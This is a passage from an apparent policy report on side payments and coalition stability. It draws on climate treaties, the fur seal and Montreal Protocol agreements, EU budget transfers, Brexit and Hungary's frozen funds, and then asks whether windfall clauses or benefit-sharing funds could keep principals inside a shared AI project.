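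When countries differ, Chander and Tulkens add transfers that compensate each country for its extra abatement costs. All countries share the total of these costs in proportion to how much they value abatement. In the example with one keen country, that country would pay each of the others 282, leaving each with about 152. This is more than the 28.5 each would get if every country acted alone, but less than the 252.5 it would get by leaving a treaty that the rest continue.

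Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, calls the two positions the "small stable coalitions" thesis and the "grand stable coalition" thesis. Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens (2007), in *Climate Coalitions*, tested both in one climate model. With suitable transfers, worldwide cooperation was in the core, but it was not stable against a single country leaving.

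Finus objects that the γ-core relies on a very strong implicit punishment. If one of ten identical countries leaves, the other nine can still get 41.5 each by cooperating but only 9.5 by breaking up, so each loses 32 by punishing the leaver. Chander had argued in *The gamma-core and coalition formation* (2007) that farsighted countries might break up anyway, because this would eventually bring everyone back together. Each would lose 32 a year during the breakdown and gain 8.5 a year once the leaver returned. With no discounting, it would take about four years of restored cooperation to make up for a one-year breakdown. The threat would not deter a leaver that expected the others to give in first.

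Worldwide treaties can survive a country's departure. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012 and the United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, but the other parties kept both treaties in force. A government thinking of leaving therefore has little reason to expect everyone else to stop cooperating.

### Sharing the seal harvest

In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea in the North Pacific. Hunting at sea was wasteful because many seals sank before hunters could recover them, and many of those killed were females with pups on land. Taking a limited number of seals on the breeding islands, which belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan, was more efficient. But Canada had no such islands and Japan had only a small herd, so both needed a reason to give up their hunting fleets.

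The treaty gave them a share of the skins taken on land:

| Owner of the herd | Share of skins it delivered |
|---|---|
| United States | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan |
| Russia | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan |
| Japan | 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia |

The United States also advanced 200,000 dollars each to Britain and Japan, which it would recover from later deliveries. The herd on the American islands grew from about 200,000 seals in 1912 to well over a million by 1940. The treaty ended in 1941 after Japan withdrew, complaining that the seals were damaging its fisheries. The United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed a new treaty in 1957 that again gave Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the American and Soviet harvests.

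The payments came out of the gains from cooperating, so the treaty needed no outside sponsor. They also rose and fell with the harvest, so Canada and Japan gained if the herds recovered. Having only four countries helped too. In the standard model, four identical countries would need a subsidy of 6 to hold together a treaty worth 32, while ten would need 315 for a treaty worth 500.

Members also had reasons besides money to comply. They refused to import skins taken at sea, and Britain's participation closed the London market, the centre of the trade, to them. Canada's fleet had already shrunk as seals became scarce, so Canada needed less compensation to agree. The choice of the same shares in 1957 suggests that the payments mattered, but it doesn't show how many countries would have signed without them.

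### Money and trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It banned trade in these chemicals between members and non-members, and later extended the ban to some products containing them. Developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals got an extra ten years to comply.

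China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and asked for financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Its first budget was 160 million dollars for three years, with up to 80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Donors have contributed more than 4 billion dollars, and they set the budget for 2024–2026 at 965 million.

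The timing suggests that the money mattered to China and India. But the trade ban was also becoming more costly for them as more of their potential trading partners joined, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. This all happened within a few years, and no comparable treaty used only one of the measures.

The measures may also have depended on each other. In the model with ten identical countries, a trade penalty of 20 on any country that leaves would lower the subsidy from 315 to 115. The penalty is strongest when almost every country belongs, because an outsider then has hardly anyone to trade with. Payments can help a treaty reach that level of membership, after which the trade ban may keep countries in at little cost. The fund also made the ban easier to defend, since a poor country could join, and so avoid the ban, without paying for the new equipment itself.

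The donors had unusually good reasons to pay. The US government estimated in 1988 that the benefits of its own reductions would exceed their costs even if no other country acted. The United States was therefore like the keen country in the example. The substitutes were also cheap enough that paying other countries to cooperate cost little compared with those benefits.

### Climate finance and climate clubs

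Climate finance involves far more money but provides less evidence about membership. The OECD estimates that rich countries provided and mobilized 115.9 billion dollars for developing countries in 2022, meeting their goal of 100 billion a year two years late. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least 300 billion a year by 2035. Almost every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, which lets each set its own target, so a country can join without doing much. If the money has an effect, it is more likely to change how ambitious those targets are than how many countries belong.

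A climate club would require more of its members. Sælen's *Side-payments* describes a few enthusiastic countries starting the club and then paying others to join. These first countries would be in the same position as the five committed countries above, which could afford to recruit all the others but would do better to stop at three.

William Nordhaus proposed a club that relies on tariffs instead of side payments. In the simulations in *Climate Clubs* (2015), only treaties with minimal abatement were stable without penalties, while small tariffs on imports from non-members could hold together a large coalition that made deep cuts. The European Union has begun charging importers for the carbon emitted in producing steel, cement and some other goods, starting with imports in 2026. It reduces the charge if the exporting country has a carbon price. Turkey and India are setting up carbon markets,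 though both also have domestic reasons to do so.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty has to enforce participation, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The ban on trade in CFCs affected a narrow group of products, while almost all exports take energy to produce. He recommends separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases, some of which would be easier to enforce.

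Side payments are themselves hard to enforce. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, points out that models with transfers ignore free-riding between donors and recipients. A donor may stop paying after the recipient has acted, or the recipient may take the money and do little. In 2021 a group of rich countries offered South Africa 8.5 billion dollars, mostly in loans, to help it move away from coal. The United States withdrew in 2025, while the other donors continued. South Africa can slow its plans if the money doesn't arrive, but it can't easily reopen a coal plant it has closed.

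## Have budget payments kept countries inside the European Union?

Members of the European Union (EU) pay each other through a common budget every year. A court can enforce the rules, so a donor can't simply stop paying as the United States did in South Africa. These payments have helped win governments' consent to new treaties, new members and larger budgets. There is much less evidence that they have kept any country from leaving. Britain left even though it received a large refund on its contributions, and Hungary stayed while the EU withheld billions from it.

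### Who pays and who receives

Countries contribute mostly in proportion to their national income. The rest comes mainly from customs duties, a share of value-added tax (VAT) and a charge on plastic waste. Much of the budget goes back to members as farm subsidies and funds for poorer regions. Countries that pay in more than they get back are net contributors, and those that get back more are net recipients. Germany pays more than a fifth of the budget, according to ZDFheute's *Streit um EU-Haushalt*. The German Economic Institute put Germany's net contribution in 2023 at about 17 billion euros and Poland's net receipts at about 8 billion.

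These balances depend on which payments one counts. European Sources Online describes a recalculation for 1996 that left out two categories of payment. The recalculation lowered Germany's net contribution from 10.9 to 7.4 billion ecu (the euro's predecessor) and turned Britain's net contribution of 2.3 billion into a gain of 420 million. German and Dutch officials disputed the method.

The balances also leave out the gains from trade, which are much larger. The budget is about 1 percent of members' income. Jan in 't Veld, an economist at the European Commission, estimated in 2019 that the single market had raised the EU's output by 8 to 9 percent. A net contributor can therefore gain much more from membership than it pays into the budget.

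European Union members finance the budget themselves, so budget payments are side payments, like those a country keen on a climate treaty makes to the other members. No outside sponsor adds to the total.

### What governments received for their consent

The structural funds pay for roads, training and business development, mostly in regions with output per head below 75 percent of the average. In 1988 the members agreed to double these funds by 1993, and the funds' share of the budget rose from about 16 to 31 percent. The members were creating the single market at the time, and poorer countries feared that richer regions would gain most from it.

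Spain then demanded another fund before it would accept the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which led to the euro. The resulting Cohesion Fund paid about 15 billion ecu between 1993 and 1999 for transport and environmental projects in Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland, which qualified because their income per head was below 90 percent of the average. Spain received more than half of the money.

Britain had a different complaint. Most of the budget went to farming, and Britain had relatively few farmers. By 1984 the Community, as the EU then was, was running out of money, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher refused to let it raise more until Britain got a refund. The leaders agreed on one at Fontainebleau that June:

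$$\text{rebate} = 0.66 \times (\text{share of VAT payments} - \text{share of spending}) \times \text{total spending in member countries}.$$

If Britain made 20 percent of the VAT payments and received 10 percent of 30 billion ecu in spending, the gap would be 3 billion ecu and the rebate about 2 billion. In the decade before the Brexit referendum, the rebate was worth about 3 to 5.5 billion pounds a year.

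The other members had to cover the cost of the British rebate, and some soon wanted corrections of their own. Germany paid a reduced share from the start. From 2002, Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden each paid only a quarter of their normal share of the rebate. For 2021–2027, these four and Denmark have fixed reductions in their budget contributions, totalling about 7.6 billion euros a year. EU leaders settled the amounts in July 2020, when they needed every member's consent to borrow for a pandemic recovery fund. During those talks, Austria's yearly reduction rose from 237 to 565 million euros.

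Governments justified nearly all of these payments by need or fairness, but the recipients could usually also block something that the others wanted:

| Payment | Official justification | What the others wanted |
|---|---|---|
| British rebate, 1984 | Britain paid too much for its level of prosperity | More revenue for the Community |
| Mediterranean programmes, 1985 | New competition for southern farmers | Greek consent to Spain and Portugal joining |
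| Larger structural funds, 1988 | Poorer regions might fall behind | Support for the single market |
| Cohesion Fund, 1992 | Poorer members had to invest while cutting deficits | Spanish consent to the Maastricht Treaty |
| Corrections, 2020 | Some net contributors paid too much | Consent to joint borrowing |

These governments could threaten to block a new agreement. They would lose much less by doing that than by leaving, because a government that vetoes a treaty keeps all the benefits it already has. The payments are therefore better evidence of what it takes to get members to accept a new agreement than of what it takes to keep them from leaving.

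### Need or bargaining power?

In *Net Financial Transfers in the European Union* (1997), the political scientist Clifford Carrubba argued that governments wanting more integration use the transfers to buy the votes of governments with less supportive voters, because those governments take a greater political risk by agreeing. He found that countries with less supportive voters did tend to receive more. His argument is hard to test because the money may make voters more supportive, hiding the low support that prompted the payments.

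Other studies found that need explains a good deal of the transfers. *Fiscal equalisation* compared the transfers of 1986–97 with an ideal scheme based on income and special needs. Richer countries contributed more, as the scheme requires, and most of its other predictions also appeared to hold. *Redistribution in the European Union and the Enlargement* found that differences in prosperity explained part of the transfers in the Union of 15 members, but that small countries also received more than their level of development justified. These countries had more votes in the Council, where governments decide, than their populations warranted.

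The two explanations are compatible. A formula based on income can decide which regions qualify, while governments bargain over the total amount and any exceptions. The Cohesion Fund was open only to poorer members, but it might not have been created without Spain's power to block the treaty.

### Did the money make voters more attached?

A government may accept a payment and still lose a referendum on membership. In June 2016 Britain voted to leave by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, and some of the places that had received the most EU money voted to leave by larger margins, with 56.5 percent for Leave in Cornwall and 62 percent in Blaenau Gwent, in the Welsh valleys. But these places received the money because they were poor, and poor places tended to vote Leave anyway, so the totals alone don't show how the money affected the vote.

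In *Who voted for Brexit?*, Becker, Fetzer and Novy (2017) compared 380 local authority areas across the United Kingdom. Their summary of the work lists structural funds, trade and immigration among the measures of exposure to the EU. Exposure through trade and immigration explained relatively little of the difference in the Leave vote between areas. Education, past dependence on manufacturing, low income and high unemployment explained much more. The study shows what kinds of places voted Leave, but it can't show how Cornwall would have voted without its grants.

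Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020) came closer to answering that question by looking at Wales and Cornwall. Regions below the 75 percent threshold qualified for the highest level of funding, so places just on either side of a regional border could receive very different amounts even though they were otherwise likely to be similar. The Leave vote was not noticeably lower on the funded side, as it should have been if the money bought support for the EU.

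Crescenzi and colleagues did find less hostility to the EU where the funds came with tangible improvements in the local job market. This second result is less certain, because places where jobs improved may have differed in other ways. The border comparison could also miss benefits that spread, for example if people on the unfunded side commuted to new jobs on the funded side. Another study of the referendum, *Money Can't Buy EU Love* (Fidrmuc, Hulényi and Tunalı, 2017), found no significant link between the funds and the vote.

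Results for the EU as a whole are more favourable. Rodríguez-Pose and Dijkstra (2021), in *Does Cohesion Policy reduce EU discontent and Euroscepticism?*, studied votes for Eurosceptic parties in more than 63,000 electoral districts and concluded that places with more cohesion investment had a lower anti-EU vote, after allowing for other differences between them. The European Commission's regional policy department published an earlier version of the paper. The department runs these programmes, so it has an obvious interest in the result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

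The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Someone who wants to stay in the EU may vote for a Eurosceptic party to protest about wages or immigration, whereas the referendum was a direct vote on membership. The larger study also covers countries where the funds are a far bigger part of public investment than in Britain, and it has to adjust statistically for poor places getting more money, a problem the border comparison largely avoids. The border comparison is the better evidence for Britain, but it provides little evidence about Poland or Portugal, where the same policy might have worked better.

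Diermeier and Bayerlein (2025) report that Euroscepticism has grown steadily in the poorer regions of eastern Europe since they joined the EU, despite billions in cohesion money. It might have grown faster without the money, so their finding doesn't refute the larger study. They recommend that the EU focus less on the amounts spent and more on noticeable growth and how visible its projects are.

### Why didn't the rebate keep Britain in?

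In 2018 Britain would have owed the EU about 17 billion pounds without its rebate. It paid about 13 billion and got about 4 billion back in EU spending, so its net contribution was about 9 billion, or 0.4 percent of national income. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has assumed that leaving will lower productivity by about 4 percent in the long run. If that is roughly right, Britain's excess, measured in money alone, was well below zero, and it had no financial reason to leave.

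Many voters were weighing something other than budget payments. On the day of the referendum, Michael Ashcroft, a former Conservative politician, polled more than 12,000 voters on the main reason for their vote. Among Leave voters, 49 percent chose the principle that decisions about the United Kingdom should be made there, and a third chose control over immigration and borders. The immigration result is consistent with the finding by Becker and colleagues that local immigration explained little, because people can care about immigration to the country without having much of it where they live.

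A bigger refund might not have swayed voters who cared most about who makes the laws. If utility is transferable, some sum would have compensated them, but refunding Britain's whole net contribution would have been worth only about 135 pounds a year to each person. Before the vote, Prime Minister David Cameron renegotiated welfare payments to migrants and sought an exemption from "ever closer union", but he did not seek a larger rebate.

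The rebate also went to the Treasury, so voters had no particular reason to notice it. The Leave campaign's claim that Britain sent the EU 350 million pounds a week ignored it. Voters decided whether Britain stayed, and the rebate could hardly persuade those who didn't know it existed.

The rebate may still have helped to keep Britain in for the 32 years before the referendum. The opposition Labour Party's 1983 manifesto promised to leave, and a continuing dispute over money might have led the party to keep that position. In 2016, about 2 percent of voters changing sides would have reversed the result, and nobody can tell how many more would have voted Leave without the rebate.

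Britain also had to pay a settlement when it left. This covers its share of the budget until the end of 2020, its part of spending that members had already agreed, and liabilities such as the pensions of EU staff. At the end of 2023, the Treasury estimated the total at about 30 billion pounds, roughly equal to three and a half years of Britain's net contributions. Britain had already paid about 24 billion of it. The settlement was a weak exit penalty because most of it covered commitments that Britain would also have had to meet as a member.

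### The negotiations over the 2028–2034 budget

The next seven-year budget needs the consent of all 27 governments. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, proposed 1,582.5 billion euros at 2025 prices. Libnanews' *EU budget* compares this with 1,270.5 billion in the current budget. Costa's total is about a quarter higher than the current budget but lower than the Commission's original proposal. The leaders met on 26 November 2026 but failed to agree, and they planned to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Сега's *Дебатите за бюджета на ЕС за 2027 г. приключиха преждевременно* (2026).

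Costa's budget would give 42.4 percent to farming, fisheries and cohesion, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). Seventeen southern and eastern members, the "Friends of Cohesion", defend this spending. Germany, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria, which provide 40 percent of the contributions according to Origo's *Merzék elutasították az ír javaslatot* (2026), want a smaller budget. Costa's plan cut cohesion spending by 8 billion euros from the previous draft. Mediafax's *Președintele Consiliului European propune reducerea bugetului UE* (2026) describes this as the first cut to cohesion since the talks began. At the November summit, a large majority opposed cutting it.

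The present reductions in budget payments for the five net contributors apply only until the end of 2027. Austria wants to keep its reduction after that, according to Bonini's *Single fund, overall resources, common debt* (2025). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has also called for "corrections on the revenue side", according to The Business Times' *EU leaders' chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft* (2026). The Friends of Cohesion reject such reductions, as the Italian and Romanian leaders confirmed in a joint message described in Calea Europeană's *Cursă contra-cronometru pentru bugetul UE* (2026). EU leaders postponed the question in December 2025, and Agence Europe (2026) still listed it as unresolved in June.

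The Council of the European Union's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), a draft of June 2026, includes "strong safeguards" for the rule of law. It would also require each country to draw up a national plan that combines investments with reforms, including those the EU recommends in its rule-of-law reports. Merz has added another condition, that all 27 members help pay for long-term support to Ukraine. Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic are reluctant to do so.

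Each government can withhold its consent in these talks, so none has to threaten to leave. If they miss the deadline, the EU treaties extend the 2027 spending limits. That would suit governments that want a smaller budget, but the five with corrections would lose them. Recipients would risk delays, because the programmes that pay them also need renewing. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle, but not much reason to do so early.

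### What withheld money did in Hungary

A rule that took effect in 2021 lets the EU suspend payments when a member's breaches of the rule of law put the budget at risk. In 2022 it froze 55 percent of the commitments in three Hungarian cohesion programmes, as Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) reports. The reasons included corruption and weak controls on public contracts. Other conditions held up further cohesion funds and Hungary's pandemic recovery money.

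Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government made some judicial reforms, and in December 2023 the Commission judged them sufficient to release about 12.1 billion dollars to Hungary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). The release came one day before a summit at which Hungary could have blocked the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán left the room and let the other leaders decide. The Commission denied that the release was connected to the summit, but the European Parliament took it to court over the release. Withholding the money gave Hungary a reason to reform, and perhaps also a reason to use its veto to get the money released.

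Much larger changes followed the election of April 2026, which Péter Magyar won partly by promising closer ties with the EU. Within weeks his government applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. It also strengthened the national anti-corruption authority and revised the rules on public contracts (Pala, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, 2026). In May the Commission agreed to unlock 16.4 billion euros: 10 billion from the recovery fund, 4.2 billion in cohesion funds, and 2.2 billion that would follow as Hungary completed its reforms (Cyprus Mail, *EU Commission agrees to unlock €16.4 billion for Hungary*, 2026). The EU formally ended the 2022 restrictions in October (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026).

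The prospect of the money probably sped up the reforms, since Magyar's government needed it for a weak economy and made getting it a priority. Whether the freeze helped him win is less clear. It made the cost of Orbán's policies visible, but the economy had also stagnated for about three years, and voters had other reasons to be angry about corruption.

Hungary went without billions of euros for more than three years during the freeze and did not leave the EU. The missing money was therefore not essential to keeping Hungary in, at least while it could expect to get the money back. The country still received farm subsidies and other EU funds, and its factories depended on the single market.

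A sponsor that pays only the cost of stability couldn't impose conditions like this. In the running example, the smallest subsidy leaves B with 35 and every pair indifferent between staying and leaving. If the sponsor withheld 5 from B as a sanction, A and B would have 85 in the project but could make 90 on their own. To withhold 5 safely, the sponsor would first have to pay B 40. Otherwise B would need another reason to stay, such as the trade that Hungary would have lost by leaving.

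### What would carry over to an AI project?

The sponsor of an AI project would have to find out who can withdraw each principal from the project. This might be the board or the largest shareholders in a company, and the next parliament or voters who have never heard of the subsidy in a democracy. If C is a democracy, part of its 25 could go to something its citizens would notice, such as computing time for hospitals. The Welsh and Cornish results suggest that this would help only if it improved people's lives, though those results come from regional grants rather than AI.

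The project's voting rules could also change what principals ask for. If every major decision needs unanimity, C can demand payment for agreeing to a new training run, even if it could build nothing elsewhere. A and B can limit these demands because they can leave and make 90. Spain, by contrast, could bargain hard over Maastricht partly because the others had no easy way to create the same union without it. To avoid a new payment at every decision, a sponsor could settle more decisions by majority vote, though principals that care a lot about influence might then refuse to join.

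The EU's budget cycle would be too slow for a shared AI project. By November 2026, member states had been negotiating for 16 months over amounts that would then apply for seven years. Estimates of what breakaway AI groups could build would probably be out of date long before the seven years ended.

An AI project would also lack much of what keeps countries in the EU. EU members have a common legal system, decades of shared institutions, and companies whose supply chains cross several borders. A country that leaves has to replace all of this, while a principal that leaves a new AI project might lose little besides its share of the income and its access to the system. The project would therefore depend more on a subsidy to keep its principals than the EU depends on budget payments to keep its members.

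Nobody has computed a cost of stability for the EU. Doing so would require estimating what every group of members could obtain outside the EU, and 27 countries can form more than 134 million groups. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether the EU's core is empty, or whether its payments are too small, too large or unnecessary to keep members in.

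## Could windfall clauses and benefit-sharing funds pay for stability?

Members of the European Union finance their payments to each other, but a shared AI project with an empty core needs money from outside. The profits of AI companies are an obvious source. Researchers have proposed that companies promise to give away part of any enormous profit they make, and that public funds share AI's benefits between countries. Most of this money would arrive too late or be too little to stabilize a project. Even a large fund would not stabilize it if principals could leave and keep their payments.

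### A promise made before the profits

The best-known proposal comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). A company that signs a windfall clause agrees to give away a rising share of its profits if they become very large compared with world economic output. It signs before it can realistically expect to earn that much, when the promise still costs it little.

The proposal includes a set of brackets, meant only as an illustration, that work like those of an income tax. The last column converts them into dollars for a world output of 120 trillion, roughly its present size:

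| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket given away | Profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to 120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.2 to 12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above 12 trillion |

A company with 300 billion dollars in annual profits would owe 1 percent of the 180 billion above the first threshold, or 1.8 billion. A company with 2.4 trillion in profits would owe 10.8 billion from the second bracket and 240 billion from the third. The total, 250.8 billion, is about a tenth of its profits.

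One company would have to earn about 1.22 trillion dollars for the clause to yield the 15 billion a year that the running example needs. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they placed only the oil producer Saudi Aramco above the first threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since passed that threshold, with after-tax profits of about 132 billion dollars in 2025, but it would owe well under 1 billion.

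The project in the running example earns 100 billion, too little to owe anything under a windfall clause. If another company were earning twelve times as much from AI, the project would probably have fallen far behind, and a sponsor might no longer care whether its members stayed.

The subsidy is also due from the first year. If the first large windfall came after ten years, someone would have to advance 150 billion dollars, or about 190 billion with interest at 5 percent. A lender would be unlikely to do so based on the clause alone. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper with the same title, considers a company with a 1 percent chance of earning 5 trillion a year by 2060. It estimates that signing the clause would have an expected cost of about 650 million in present value, in 2010 dollars. That amount would cover a few weeks of the subsidy.

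According to O'Keefe and colleagues, this low expected cost also makes the clause legal for American companies. Directors have to act in the company's interest, but courts let them make reasonable gifts. If a court judges the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, a possible payment of hundreds of billions can count as a modest gift, but a promise valuable enough to borrow against would be harder to defend.

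A lower threshold would bring in money sooner. A company that earned 300 billion and gave away a flat 5 percent would cover the whole 15 billion. Some leading American firms gave 5 percent of pre-tax earnings to charity in the 1960s and 1970s, so the rate has a precedent, though not at this scale. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* also criticizes the clause for starting only after AI has made a few companies extremely rich, and favors preventing such inequality.

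### Could a company get out of it?

In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike doubted that anyone could write a clause without loopholes. He imagined a company with profits of 11 trillion dollars that could rationally spend up to 10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause. Under the brackets above, the company would owe only about 2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more. But it could still outspend drafters with a budget of 10 million by 200,000 to one. In the most lopsided real case Leike describes, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two activists who had about 30,000 pounds, a ratio of less than 1,000 to one.

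Once good lawyers have examined every argument, another billion dollars of legal spending probably adds little. O'Keefe and colleagues would also make the company pay the other side's legal fees, but they admit that a company this rich might bribe or threaten the people who enforce the contract.

They have better answers to simpler ways of hiding profits. If the company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the whole group's earnings. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. And if the company sold its AI system to a firm that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe a share of it.

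The answer about sales works only if the price reflects the coming windfall. A company could sell or license an early system while buyers still expected modest profits. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a legal analysis by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, explains why English courts might not undo such a deal. They won't force a company to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. They can award damages instead, but they disregard losses they consider "remote speculation", and a judge might put a trillion-dollar profit that nobody has yet earned in that category.

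Breaking the promise could then be cheaper than keeping it. If the company that owes 250.8 billion has an even chance of winning in court, and the court would at worst award the full amount, breaking the promise would cost it at most 125.4 billion on average, plus legal fees.

The law student suggests letting a panel of experts, rather than a judge, estimate the damages, but notes that the company would push for experts who are sceptical about AI. Another suggestion is to promise shares instead of money, because English courts are more willing to enforce a promise to hand over something unique, such as a special class of shares. O'Keefe and colleagues also see an advantage in shares, because the company could still offer new investors shares with a stronger claim on its profits. Otherwise, investors might prefer competitors that hadn't signed.

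A shared project that made such a promise would face the same problem with its own members. Suppose the three principals pledged 10 percent of the project's income to people in poor countries, and any pair that left would owe nothing. The principals would have 90 to divide instead of 100, while the pairs could still make 90, 80 and 60, so the subsidy needed for stability would rise from 15 to 25. If the pledge also bound any pair that left, the subsidy would fall to 13.5.

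A clause might do more good as an exit penalty than as a source of money. Suppose the principals agree that any pair that leaves owes a little over 13 percent of its income to the principal left behind, and that nobody owes anything while all three stay. The penalty lowers what the pairs could keep just enough for the 100 to satisfy everyone, so the project needs no subsidy. If A and B left anyway, C would receive almost 12. But the principals would still have to enforce the agreement against A and B, so the problem with remedies returns.

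### OpenAI's profit cap and the stake that replaced it

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest when, in 2019, it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In early 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues) found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold.

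OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh social goals against profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth around 130 billion dollars. It will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Shares give the nonprofit more than the cap would have in ordinary outcomes and less in extreme ones. Suppose the cap had limited investors to a total of 1 trillion dollars. If OpenAI were worth 1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and 260 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI were worth 5 trillion, the nonprofit would get 4 trillion under the cap but only 1.3 trillion from the stake, leaving aside any extra shares. The nonprofit would get more under the cap if OpenAI were worth more than about 1.35 trillion.

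The cap resembled a windfall clause, and OpenAI removed it to attract investors before any windfall arrived. A principal deciding whether to stay in a project should therefore be wary of any promise that becomes expensive only later. The foundation's shares are more useful than such a promise because it can sell some at any time. A fund that sold 5 percent of its holdings each year would need about 300 billion dollars to provide the 15 billion.

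The foundation's first commitment, however, was 25 billion dollars for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Paying governments to stay in a joint project would be an odd use of a charity's money unless the project prevented serious harm.

### Three routes and three motives

Dennis and colleagues, half of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider benefits. They distinguish three routes. The routes differ in how much a country would lose if the donor stopped:

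| What donors share | Examples | What a country would lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Rented computing time | Chips and skills it already has |
| Access to AI systems | Applications, remote use of models, open models | Remote use | Open models it has downloaded |
| Financial proceeds | Cash, company shares, a global fund | Future payments | Past payments |

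Money is the most flexible of the three, since the recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else.

Donors also have different motives. Some want to speed up growth in poorer countries, where most of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty live. Others want to support technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology without depending on foreign powers. Governments may also have geopolitical motives, such as winning allies and customers or getting other countries to accept safety standards.

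A donor with geopolitical aims has the clearest reason to make payments depend on membership. Support for self-determination can make a shared project less stable. For example, if a donor gave B and C enough chips to raise the value of their partnership from 60 to 70, without making the full project more valuable, the subsidy needed to keep the project stable would rise from 15 to 20.

Dennis and colleagues describe a possible "grand bargain" in which countries get access to AI's benefits if they join international safety agreements. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology. But they warn that a powerful state could let a country become dependent on its AI systems and then threaten to cut off access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect rivalry between the United States and China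 to shape most benefit sharing. They see a discouraging precedent in global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic material for research but usually received little of the benefit.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". It combines redistributing money, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A country could meet a safety condition without belonging to any particular project, so a government that left the shared project but kept to the safety rules could still qualify.

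### How much money is on offer?

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help poorer countries build up computing power, data and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for contributions in February 2026, when he put the target at 3 billion dollars. Contributions would be voluntary, and even if donors met the target, the money would cover only about ten weeks of the subsidy in the running example.

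Other pledges are smaller. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced about $100 million for AI development in Africa in 2023, and an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for developing countries a year later. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, started with $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies. Together, these three pledges would cover about two weeks of the subsidy. They are for AI tools, training and infrastructure, so using them to keep a project together would take money from the people they are meant to help.

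Governments could provide far more money by taxing AI profits and increasing foreign aid, but their record on aid promises is not encouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies and use the income for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version that would also give people votes in the companies. Such a fund could start paying out well before any company earned a windfall, but large stakes would be very expensive, and companies often have defences that stop one buyer from acquiring even 10 to 15 percent of their shares.

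Benefit-sharing funds already exist to some extent. Norway built its wealth fund from oil revenue, but the fund, now worth roughly 2 trillion dollars, also profits from AI because it holds shares in most large technology companies. In August 2025 the United States government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel. Both countries hold these assets for their own citizens. An international project could draw on such a fund only if the country that owns it had its own reason to pay.

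### Why the payments have to stop when a principal leaves

Suppose a fund does have 15 billion a year. If it gives each principal 5 whether or not it stays, the value of every pair rises by 10 and the shortfall stays the same:

| | AB | AC | BC | Needed for a stable division | Available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 90 | 80 | 60 | 115 | 100 | 15 |
| 5 each, whatever happens | 100 | 90 | 70 | 130 | 115 | 15 |
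| 5 each, only if all three stay | 90 | 80 | 60 | 115 | 115 | 0 |

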